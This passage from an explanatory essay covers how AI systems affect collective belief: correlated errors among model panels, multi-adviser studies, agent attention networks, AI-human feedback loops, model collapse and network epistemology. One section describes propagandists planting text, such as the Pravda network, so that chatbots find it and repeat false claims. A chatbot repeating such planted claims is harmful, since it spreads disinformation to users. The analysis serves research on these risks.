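| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The leading models made fewer errors but shared more of them, and models from different companies shared about as many as models from the same company. Adding weaker models made the evidence more independent, because their mistakes were mostly unrelated to those of the leading models, but it didn't always make the vote more accurate. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a second benchmark, about safety, but on this one it was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies. The number of independent models a panel is equivalent to therefore indicates how much voting can add, but not how accurate the result will be.

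Part of the overlap may come from errors in the benchmark. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, all the models that answer correctly count as making the same mistake. This matters most for models with few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for the difficulty of each question barely changed the correlation among leading models on this benchmark, but they couldn't establish what caused the correlation.

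Other tests also find that models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people share errors too, but fewer of them. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time.

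*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports this rate as 87% for multiple-choice questions about Colombian law.

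Shared training text is a likely reason that different AI models make the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four families on the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they described accurately, but their errors were on the same features and in the same direction. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four families were trained on.

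A vote can still help someone who doesn't know which model to trust. In Kohli's main test, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, the best model 71.8% and the panel 72.0%. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

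Adding more models to a panel doesn't remove the error they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest error rate that a majority vote can reach when a common factor affects all the models. If each model is right 80% of the time and the common factor accounts for half of the variation behind their errors, the majority will still be wrong on 12% of questions, even with an unlimited number of models.

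Results in mathematics are much more favourable. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a panel of models from different families solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by one model. On 30 competition problems, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% when using the one model's own most common answer. The panel's models never all gave the same wrong answer on those 30 problems, but they did on 4% of problems in a larger olympiad set, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad ten-option test.

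Agreement among chatbots is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a treatment works, than when it is a mathematics problem. Two models that get the same mathematics problem wrong usually give different answers, because many wrong answers are possible. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree.

The theorem about influence also requires independent errors, so it doesn't apply when chatbots' errors are correlated. Suppose chatbots together have half the influence over a population's beliefs, and their errors correlate at 0.56. Dividing that half among any number of chatbots, rather than giving it all to one, reduces the typical error they contribute by at most a quarter, since √0.56 is about 0.75. Even if each chatbot's influence shrank toward zero, the consensus would still contain their shared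 error.

### How people use a panel of AI advisers

The panels discussed so far used a fixed rule to combine votes. A person who asks several AI systems has to decide how to weigh their answers, and may treat agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's predictions. They gave 348 people three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time, and then made a final prediction. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. The data did not show that people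 with five advisers did better than people with one.

In the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it 60% of the time when one of the three advisers agreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three disagreed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Unanimous advice also made people more likely to correct their own mistakes, so a single dissenter helped some people and hurt others. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and people may treat real chatbots differently.

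Disagreement can also mislead. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often an ideal panel of independent advisers will look divided, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a divided panel 61% of the time. A user who gives up whenever advisers disagree would discard a majority answer that is almost always right. Users also can't tell from unanimity alone whether the advisers are all right or all wrong.

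These calculations suggest a way to check for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Independent advisers of a given accuracy should disagree at a predictable rate. If the members of a real panel disagree much less often, they may be making the same mistakes. However, Sasahara and colleagues warn that easy questions or unequal accuracy can also reduce disagreement.

### How widely attention spreads

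A person may have hundreds of sources available and take in only a few. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in groups of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to read and respond to each other's messages. Each agent scores its sources by how much it hears from them and how central they are in the network. It then weights each source in proportion to its score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the attention width.

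Suppose an agent has ten sources and one scores twice as high as each of the others. At β = 1, that source gets 18% of the agent's attention. Raising β to 10 spreads attention more widely and cuts the source's share to 11%, while lowering β to 0.1 narrows attention and raises the share to 99%. If the same source scores highest for nearly everyone and attention is narrow enough, a population of any size is worth at most eight independent agents. Wide attention makes a population worth its full number only if everyone has the same number of links and the links are mutual. Even with wide attention, the million people around the celebrity would be worth only 144 independent agents.

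In one experiment, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the most central agent was confidently wrong. Widening the agents' attention raised the share of problems the group solved by 64 percentage points. In a game where 16 agents had to find a hidden adversary, the gain was 61 points. When the researchers removed the misleading source, narrow attention no longer caused the group's performance to collapse. The agents all ran on the same small language model, so we can't infer much about the size of the effects in people. But a feed ranker that shows everybody the same few popular accounts narrows their attention similarly, and the result then depends on whether those accounts are right.

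### Sources that never change their minds

A stubborn source influences others and never changes its own position. The last column of the table on AI influence shows this case, where the AI keeps all of its past answer. If people have only their old evidence to discuss, they eventually agree with a stubborn source completely, however little weight they give it. This can be slow. At 1% weight per round, people take 69 rounds to move halfway to the source's position.

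Fresh evidence limits the damage without removing it. Let belief run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the truth. In each round, people give 1% weight to a source fixed at 0, 4% to fresh evidence that averages 1, and 95% to what they already believe. Belief stops changing when

x = 0.95x + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 0,

which gives x = 0.8. More time doesn't help, and neither does a larger population. In general, belief settles at e / (e + s), where e is the weight on fresh evidence and s is the weight on the stubborn source. If people cut the weight on fresh evidence from 4% to 1%, belief falls to 0.5 even though the source has become no louder. A decline in reporting or research therefore also makes a population easier to mislead.

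An outdated textbook can be a stubborn source without being hostile, and so can a chatbot whose developer has stopped updating it. A source fixed at the truth would help. Someone who stubbornly keeps using an unpopular treatment can also help if others can see the results, because this keeps producing evidence about the treatment. Unlike these sources, a propagandist chooses a position for its effect and works to increase s.

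### Automated accounts and planted content

AI makes it easy to run many accounts that look like separate people. If one operator controls them all, their errors correlate perfectly, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. A reader who mistakes them for independent people will give them far more weight than that. If someone follows 100 accounts and trusts them equally, a single automated account supplies the 1% in the example above. An account that nobody reads has no influence, so the number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of the harm it does.

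Researchers have documented networks of accounts that appear to post AI-written text, but have less evidence that these networks change beliefs. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of which promoted suspicious websites. They found the network because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake, so their search would have missed more careful operators. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its products did little harm, and it can study only the operations it detects.

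Propagandists can also reach people through chatbots, by publishing text that chatbots may find in a search or be trained on. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about 33% of the time.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the scale of the problem later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly because reliable sources hardly cover some subjects, rather than because the network has manipulated the models in general.

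The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to spread them. Its 33% figure is therefore closer to a measure of how chatbots respond to deliberate misuse than of what ordinary users see. Neither test measured how often people ask such questions or what they believe afterwards, and chatbots have changed a lot since then.

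If Alyukov and colleagues are right about the cause, an average over many subjects is the wrong measure of the danger. Where reliable coverage is plentiful, e is large and planted text has little effect. For an obscure local dispute, or in the first hours of a crisis, e may be close to zero. Belief can then settle near the planted source's claim, even if that source gets very little attention.

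## Does the AI learn from people it has already influenced?

People can correct an AI system that keeps learning from the public, which makes it look safer than a source that never updates, but those people have also been reading its answers. Part of what they write down as their beliefs came from the AI. If the developer trains the next version on their text, the AI takes in its own earlier answers as if they were new observations.

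Suppose ten doctors have each tried a treatment on one patient. An AI pools their reports into a conclusion based on ten patients. Each doctor adds those ten to her own patient and becomes as confident as if she had seen 11. The AI then reads all ten doctors again and adds up their evidence, which now seems to come from 110 patients. After one more exchange the total is 1,110, though only ten patients took the treatment.

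This double counting makes everyone too confident, so the next real patient hardly affects what they think. It can also distort the conclusion if the loop repeats some people's evidence more than others'. Theorists have studied these two effects in separate models.

### How the loop shifts influence

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI to DeGroot updating. Each person starts with one signal and gets no further evidence. The AI has no evidence of its own, so its first answer is a weighted average of what people believed before they talked. From then on, the AI and the people update together:

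a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

Here a is the AI's answer, pᵢ is person i's belief, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j. The persistence ρ is the share of its previous answer that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the data the AI learns from. The reliance βᵢ is the weight person i gives to the AI.

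Everyone, including the AI, eventually settles on the consensus

P = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + Σᵢ zᵢ), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹.

In this formula, p(0) lists the starting beliefs, I is the identity matrix, and B is a matrix with the reliances on its diagonal. The term αp(0) is the AI's first answer. The term zTp(0) adds people's beliefs after their first conversation, weighted by how much those beliefs later reach the AI through the network. If ρ is close to 1, z is small and the AI's first answer dominates.

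Suppose a population has two groups, with the majority twice as large as the minority. People are four times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other (a homophily of 4). Majority members therefore give eight ninths of their attention to their own group, and minority members give two thirds to theirs. The majority's evidence suggests that a treatment shortens an illness by one day, and the minority's suggests that it does nothing. The efficient benchmark is 0.667 days. Without an AI, the population settles on 0.75 days, a learning gap of 0.083, because the minority hears more from the majority than the majority hears from the minority.

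Now everyone gives 30% weight to an AI that learns from each group in proportion to its size. Its first answer is 0.667, which matches the benchmark. Meanwhile, people have talked to each other, and the majority has moved to 0.889 and the minority to 0.333. The weighted average of those beliefs is 0.704, so an AI with a persistence of 0.5 learns some of the network's bias and moves to 0.685. Everyone eventually settles on 0.705.

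| | Training weight on the majority: 2/3 | Training weight on the majority: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without AI | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Gap with AI, persistence 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.165 |
| Gap with AI, persistence 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.206 |

In this example, the consensus is always a weighted average of 0.75, where people would settle without the AI, and the training weight on the majority. The training weight counts for 55% of that average when persistence is 0.5 and 82% when it is 0.9. A slow AI keeps repeating its first answer, which it formed from people's original evidence. This helps if the AI weighted that evidence well, but otherwise it does more damage than a fast AI would.

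### How slow is slow enough?

A developer who knew this society in detail could choose the training weight to suit it. At a persistence of 0.5, any weight on the majority between 0.44 and 0.75 reduces the gap, and 0.60 removes it. With slower updating, at a persistence of 0.9, the helpful range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.75, and the best weight is 0.65.

High persistence is more useful to a developer who doesn't know the network. As persistence approaches 1, the consensus approaches the AI's first answer, and the best training weight approaches the majority's share of the population, regardless of how people are linked or how much they use the AI.

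Acemoglu and colleagues call an improvement robust if the same training weight reduces the learning gap at every level of homophily in a given range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the AI. They prove that a range of training weights gives a robust improvement when persistence is above a threshold, which is at least 0.5, and that essentially none does when persistence is below it.

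A fast AI can fail even with the weight of 2/3 that worked well in the example. Suppose homophily is 40, the minority gives the AI 30% weight and the majority gives it 5%. Without the AI the gap is 0.127. An AI with a persistence of 0.5 raises it to 0.190, because minority members replace much of their own group's evidence with an answer that mostly reflects the majority's. The majority barely uses the AI, so it gains little from the minority in return. With a persistence of 0.9 the gap is 0.124, almost the same as without the AI, and with 0.99 it falls to 0.025.

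The theorem covers more segregated societies than the one in the first example. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of homophily has to start above 4 and extend past 40. The formulas in the proof then give a persistence threshold of about 0.98 even for the narrowest range allowed, and about 0.992 if homophily can reach 100. A persistence of 0.9 is therefore too low for a robust improvement, even though it did well in the example.

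This test is very demanding because it includes societies where one group relies on the AI for nearly everything and the other almost never uses it. A developer with reasonable data on its users could rule out most of these societies. A fast AI that fails the test may still help people learn in most real societies.

### Whose beliefs go into the training data

Developers only partly control the training weights, because people who post more supply more text, whether or not they know more, and some groups are far more visible online than others. The table shows the learning gap under three training weights in the two-group society when persistence is 0.5 and everyone gives the AI 10% weight.

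| Homophily | No AI | 0.4 on the majority | 2/3 on the majority | 0.9 on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.216 |

The last column illustrates a general result for groups that rely on the AI equally. If the majority is π times the size of the minority and the majority's training weight is above π²/(π² + 1), the AI always makes learning worse, and more homophily widens the gap. When π is 2, the threshold is 0.8.

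Favouring the minority has less predictable effects. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority's training weight is below one half and people rely on the AI only a little, the AI helps at intermediate levels of homophily and does harm at low and high ones. When homophily is 1.2, the network has hardly any bias to correct, so the AI overcorrects. When it is 4, the AI's bias and the network's nearly cancel out. When it is 100, the two groups barely talk to each other and learn about each other mostly through the AI, so its bias dominates. A developer who gives an underrepresented group the same extra weight in two countries could therefore help in one and do harm in the other.

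### One AI for every subject, or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. In this version there are two topics, and each group has evidence about only one. The true value is 1 for both topics, and people with no evidence start at 0. Each local AI learns about one topic, only from the group that has evidence on that topic. That group relies on the AI more than the other group does.

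In the two-group society with a homophily of 4, the gaps without AI are 0.25 on the majority's topic and 0.75 on the minority's. If each local AI has a persistence of 0.5, and the informed group gives it 30% weight and the other group gives it 10%, the gaps fall to 0.13 and 0.46. With the global AI from the first example, which has a training weight of 2/3, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.70.

The paper proves that local AIs always improve learning on both topics compared with no AI, and that replacing them with a global AI always makes learning worse on at least one topic. A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so the majority can gain influence only if the minority loses the same amount, and the gaps on the two topics always add up to 1. With local AIs the gaps add up to less than 1, so a global AI must have a larger gap on at least one topic.

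This result depends on assumptions that favour local AIs. The model treats people who know nothing about a topic as if they believed the value was 0, and only the local AIs can leave them out. A real general-purpose chatbot can give more weight to farmers on crops and to nurses on hospital wards, but the model doesn't allow this. The theorem is therefore an argument against using the same weights for every subject, and it does little to show whether one large system is worse than many small ones.

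### When old evidence drowns out new evidence

DeGroot updating doesn't track how confident people are in their beliefs, so it can't represent overconfidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the overconfidence that the ten doctors showed. One AI talks to N − 1 users, who don't talk to each other. New evidence arrives every round, and each user combines all the evidence she has gathered herself with the AI's latest belief. The AI does the same with the users' beliefs. Both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence, though they may discount it. The AI counts each user's evidence at λ₁ times its stated strength, and each user counts the AI's at λ₂ times.

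One unit of evidence from a user adds λ₁ units to the AI's belief, and the AI passes λ₁λ₂ units on to each of the N − 1 users. Each loop from users to the AI and back multiplies the evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the outcome depends on whether this number is above 1.

If each echo is 0.9 times as strong as the last, every piece of evidence eventually counts ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). People become overconfident, but they still learn the truth because new evidence is amplified as much as old. If each echo is 1.1 times as strong as the last, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and never outweighs it. Evidence from the first round ends up with about 117 times the weight of evidence gathered 100 rounds later. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each level. The population approached the truth at 0.9 and settled on a false value every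 time at 1.1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to pass the threshold of 1.

The theorem as printed mistakenly states that each person's private estimate fails to reach the truth. That estimate is the average of her own observations, which approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof concerns the combined belief, which includes what she hears from the AI, and the result makes sense for that belief.

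A population above the threshold is certain to be wrong, but it may be only slightly wrong. Suppose 100 users gather all the evidence and their errors are independent. If the loop multiplies evidence by 1.1, the belief they lock in is as accurate as a fair average of 42 rounds of everyone's evidence, or 4,200 observations. If the users and the AI trust each other completely, the multiplier is 100 and the locked-in belief is only as accurate as an average of about two rounds, or 200 observations, which would still be good enough for many purposes.

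The danger is greater when the early observations share an error. If the first hospitals to report on a treatment had unusually healthy patients, later results would hardly change the conclusion. The state of the world can also change. A population that became certain of a vaccine's effectiveness against one strain of a virus might not notice that it works less well against the next. And if AI advice reduces people's effort to gather evidence, as in the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, there will be fewer new observations to correct either error.

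### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in by simulating a group of 100 AI agents. Each agent played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. The opinions covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that had access to the group's opinions, then updated their own. The same small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both the agents and the authority. Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

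The instructions probably contributed to this result. They described the authority as knowledgeable and expert in the topic, told the agents how much to trust it, and required each agent to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Agents that aren't allowed to call an issue complex have trouble holding a moderate view. The topics were also matters of opinion, and no new evidence arrived during the simulation. The simulation shows that language models playing these roles can converge on an extreme view, but it can't show that people would lock in a false belief against the evidence.

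The researchers also analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

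Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new model version. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. In a further analysis of the heaviest users, which adjusted for differences between users and for changes over time, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but chance could explain four of those results, including the one for the main measure (p = 0.07).

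These data can't separate the loop from other effects of a new version. A model that is better at some tasks will attract different questions as soon as it is released, even if its developer never trained it on anything its users wrote. Users could also choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and four months of GPT-4 data are missing. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe their evidence as early-stage.

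Diversity can also fall because people give up a false theory, so a drop doesn't necessarily indicate an error. To find lock-in, researchers would need to track beliefs about a question with a known answer and check whether people become harder to correct over successive versions of the AI.

### Would people see through the loop?

In the lock-in model, neither the users nor the AI recognise their own evidence when it comes back to them. If the ten doctors and the AI kept perfect track of which patients they had already counted, the total would stay at ten. Each doctor would subtract her own patient from the AI's ten before adding the other nine to her own, and the AI would subtract the ten patients it had told her about from her next report.

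Much cruder habits would also prevent lock-in. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier is λ₂, regardless of the population's size. λ₂ is above 1 only if people treat the AI's evidence as stronger than the AI reports. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows, which would also help prevent lock-in. They also prove that lock-in can survive slow changes in trust as long as the multiplier stays above 1. If trust fell far enough to keep the multiplier below 1, the influence of old evidence would gradually fade and new evidence would outweigh it.

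People probably don't discount repeated information very well, since participants in Dasaratha and He's guessing experiments seem to have counted copied guesses as new evidence. Chatbot users have even less information to help them discount it, because they can't tell how much of an answer comes from people who had read earlier answers.

Developers can't fully correct for this either. They can try to filter out text that a chatbot wrote, but that won't remove a claim that someone read in a chatbot's answer, believed, and repeated on a forum in her own words a month later.

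### Model collapse, a problem of 2023 and 2024

The best-known worry about AI learning from itself concerns AI-written text and doesn't address people's beliefs. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a problem they called model collapse, and *Nature* published the final version of their paper in 2024. When they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, rare features of the original data disappeared and the output got worse.

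Keeping the original human data helps because errors build up when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose a model estimates an average from 1,000 human observations and then generates 1,000 artificial ones around its estimate. The next generation learns only from those. Each generation adds a new sampling error to the errors it inherits. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times that of the first model.

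Now suppose each generation adds its 1,000 artificial observations to everything collected before, including the human data. Generation k can then shift the estimate by only 1/k of its own sampling error, and the variance of the total error grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²,

which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, the typical error is only about 1.3 times that of the first model. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in 2024, in a paper that asked whether model collapse is inevitable. They found that accumulating human and artificial data together, instead of replacing one with the other, prevents the collapse.

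AI-written text has since become common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, yet new models have kept getting better. This is evidence against predictions that models would soon decline because of the text they had added to the web. It doesn't prove that AI-written text does no harm, because the models' progress has other causes.

Keeping old human data protects a model's knowledge of things that don't change, but it does much less for current events. If most new text about last week's council vote repeats a chatbot's mistaken summary, an archive from 2023 can't correct the mistake because it contains nothing about the vote.

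### If heavy use makes the AI worse

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who produce something together and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their half of the work themselves, have an AI do it, or do nothing. People gradually copy whichever choice leaves them best off. AI-assisted work takes less effort, but its quality falls as more people use AI. If a fraction x of the population uses AI, the benefit of AI-assisted work is b − mx, where b is the benefit of human work and m is the severity of this collapse.

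Take a task where b is 4.5, human work costs 2, AI-assisted work costs 1.5, and m is 2.

1. If everyone works without AI, each person gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.
2. The first person to use AI gets 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, because its quality is still high. Others follow.
3. As AI use spreads, its quality falls. The population settles where half the people use it, and AI-assisted work is then worth only 3.5.
4. Everyone now gets 2.25, which is less than before AI arrived.

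Baumann and colleagues prove that everyone ends up worse off than before whenever the population settles into a stable mixture of human and AI-assisted work. People who still do their own work are worse off because some of their partners now contribute worse work. AI users are worse off too, because in a stable mixture both groups must do equally well.

The paper concludes that society would be better off without AI for such tasks, but its own formula for the best outcome implies that some use is better than none. In this example, welfare is highest, at about 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI, though individuals have no reason to stop at that level. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as transcribing routine meetings, introducing AI improves welfare even when collapse is severe. This benefit can be lost if people who get used to AI for routine tasks go on to use it where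 their own work is more valuable.

Whether AI can reduce welfare in the model depends on m, which the paper assumes and doesn't measure. If m is zero, AI never reduces welfare. For settled knowledge, m should be low if developers keep their human data. In mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the output, heavier use might improve later versions of the AI, which would make m negative. A high m is most plausible for local or recent news, where good answers depend on people continuing to publish what they have seen for themselves.

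### How real systems close the loop

These models differ from real AI systems in ways that affect how much they can tell us.

| In the models | In practice |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer is an average of what people believe | It depends on what people write, which text developers select, and later training on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers |
| The AI updates a little in every round | Training changes in steps when a new version comes out, while web search can bring in new text at any time |
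| The AI has no independent way to find out that it is wrong (in Acemoglu and colleagues' model) | It can read new trial results and official records, run code and check proofs |
| Everyone consults the same AI | People use several, though these share many of their errors |

The second row matters most for the results on speed. The GPT-3.5 versions in WildChat date from March and June 2023 and January 2024, so the training loop took months. If people revise their views daily and a developer replaces its model every six months, an average of about 1/180 of the AI's answer changes each day. This gives a persistence of about 0.994, slightly above the thresholds calculated for the two-group society. The comparison is rough because a model that changes all at once doesn't behave exactly like one that changes gradually, but it suggests that training is slow enough for good training weights to help.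 That makes the choice of whose text to include more important than the release schedule.

Web search can complete the feedback loop much faster. For example, a chatbot might give a wrong answer about a breaking story, a few people might repeat it in posts and articles, and another person's chatbot might then find those pages and cite them as sources. Such a system has persistence close to zero, and because the story is new, it has no earlier human evidence to use. The loop is therefore most likely to cause trouble in the first hours or days of a story, when few people have first-hand evidence.

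An assessor can look for this feedback loop directly by tracking distinctive errors that an AI system makes and no earlier page contains, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation. The assessor records when the error first appears, then asks the same question every day and notes whether the chatbot cites pages written after the error and whether those pages have any source of their own. If the error also appears in the next version with web search turned off, it has probably entered the training data. Counting how many such errors return, and recording how long they last, would measure the loop's strength, which all these models have to assume.

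## Does disagreement last long enough for the better answer to win?

New evidence can correct a mistake that an AI and its users keep repeating to each other, but only if the evidence keeps coming. In the "royal family" example, the evidence stopped when bad luck among five famous doctors made everyone give up the better treatment. A population that learns by trying things needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival answers and then ends.

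### Two unlucky results

That example comes from a model by Bala and Goyal, which Zollman applied to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Researchers use whichever of two treatments they think is better, and see their own results and their neighbours'. They already know the old treatment's success rate, so they learn only from results of the new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse.

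In one of Zollman's examples, the new treatment is better, and four researchers, A to D, start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% sure of this. Only C and D, who are above 50%, try it. Each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3. The chance that both researchers get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

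What happens next depends on who sees whose results. Suppose either that all four see each other's results, or that they sit in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and each sees only the results of the two beside them.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After the results, if everyone sees everything | After the results, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
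| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

In the fully connected group, everyone is now below 50%, so nobody uses the new treatment again. In the ring, D hasn't seen C's result and tries the treatment again. If her next three results are encouraging, B, who sees them, rises to 59% and starts using it too. One more encouraging result each for B and D brings A to 53% and C to 51%, and all four then use the better treatment.

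The ring could also have failed, because a second discouraging result would have made D give up too. The chance that her results win B back before she gives up is about 42%, compared with zero in the fully connected group.

### The price of reliability

Zollman simulated the model 10,000 times for each of several networks, starting from random beliefs. Researchers found the better treatment most often in rings, less often in wheels (rings in which one member is also connected to everyone else), and least often in complete networks, where everyone is connected to everyone else. With ten researchers and treatments that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, researchers in a ring settle on the better treatment about 97% of the time, compared with about 89% in a complete network.

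In a wheel network, one member is connected to everyone else and so acts as a one-person royal family. Complete networks, where everyone is equally connected, did even worse, so the harm comes more from the number of links than from inequality. Among groups of six, a disappointing round made four times as many people change treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

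Sparse networks slow the spread of good results too, so they take much longer to reach the right answer. In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman found that strong starting opinions also keep people testing for longer. But when he combined strong opinions with few links, the disagreement never ended and the group didn't learn the truth.

### A benefit for hard problems only

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran these simulations with different parameter values and found that fewer links help only in a small range of cases (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In the original simulations, each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. The table shows why the size of the difference between treatments matters so much.

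| Success rate of the better treatment (the other is 50%) | Chance that 1,000 patients point the wrong way | Advantage of a ring of ten over a complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

Larger groups also need the protection less, because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

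The ring's extra delay is a bad trade-off for patients. If a tenth of its researchers used the worse treatment during the extra 1,957 rounds, patients would lose as many successful treatments as they would lose to the complete network's occasional errors over about 22,000 rounds. Where the effect is strongest, the two treatments are also so similar that choosing the wrong one does little harm to each patient.

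Rosenstock and colleagues point out better remedies than hiding data from people who already have too little. Researchers can agree to collect more evidence before dropping a theory, or some can keep exploring the less popular option. In a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse, complete networks did better than rings.

The survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) accepts that diversity matters only for difficult problems, and cites several experiments in which limiting what people saw of each other's solutions sometimes helped a group. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* defends the broader idea of maintaining temporary diversity, since habit and noisy communication can preserve rival solutions just as sparse networks can. This seems the stronger position, because the argument for keeping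 rival solutions until someone has tested them doesn't depend on whether cutting links between people helps.

Real networks can also have too few links. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran the model on records of real contacts between people. The community could reach the correct consensus, but less often than in most of the artificial networks. When the simulation froze the contacts at a single moment, a shared belief became very unlikely because isolated groups couldn't learn from the others.

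Later research has cast doubt on the best-known historical example of harm from too much communication. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Philosophers have often argued that because his study circulated widely, researchers abandoned the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers and revived it only in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They argue that other historical cases of such harm may be hard to find.

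### Keeping two theories in one head

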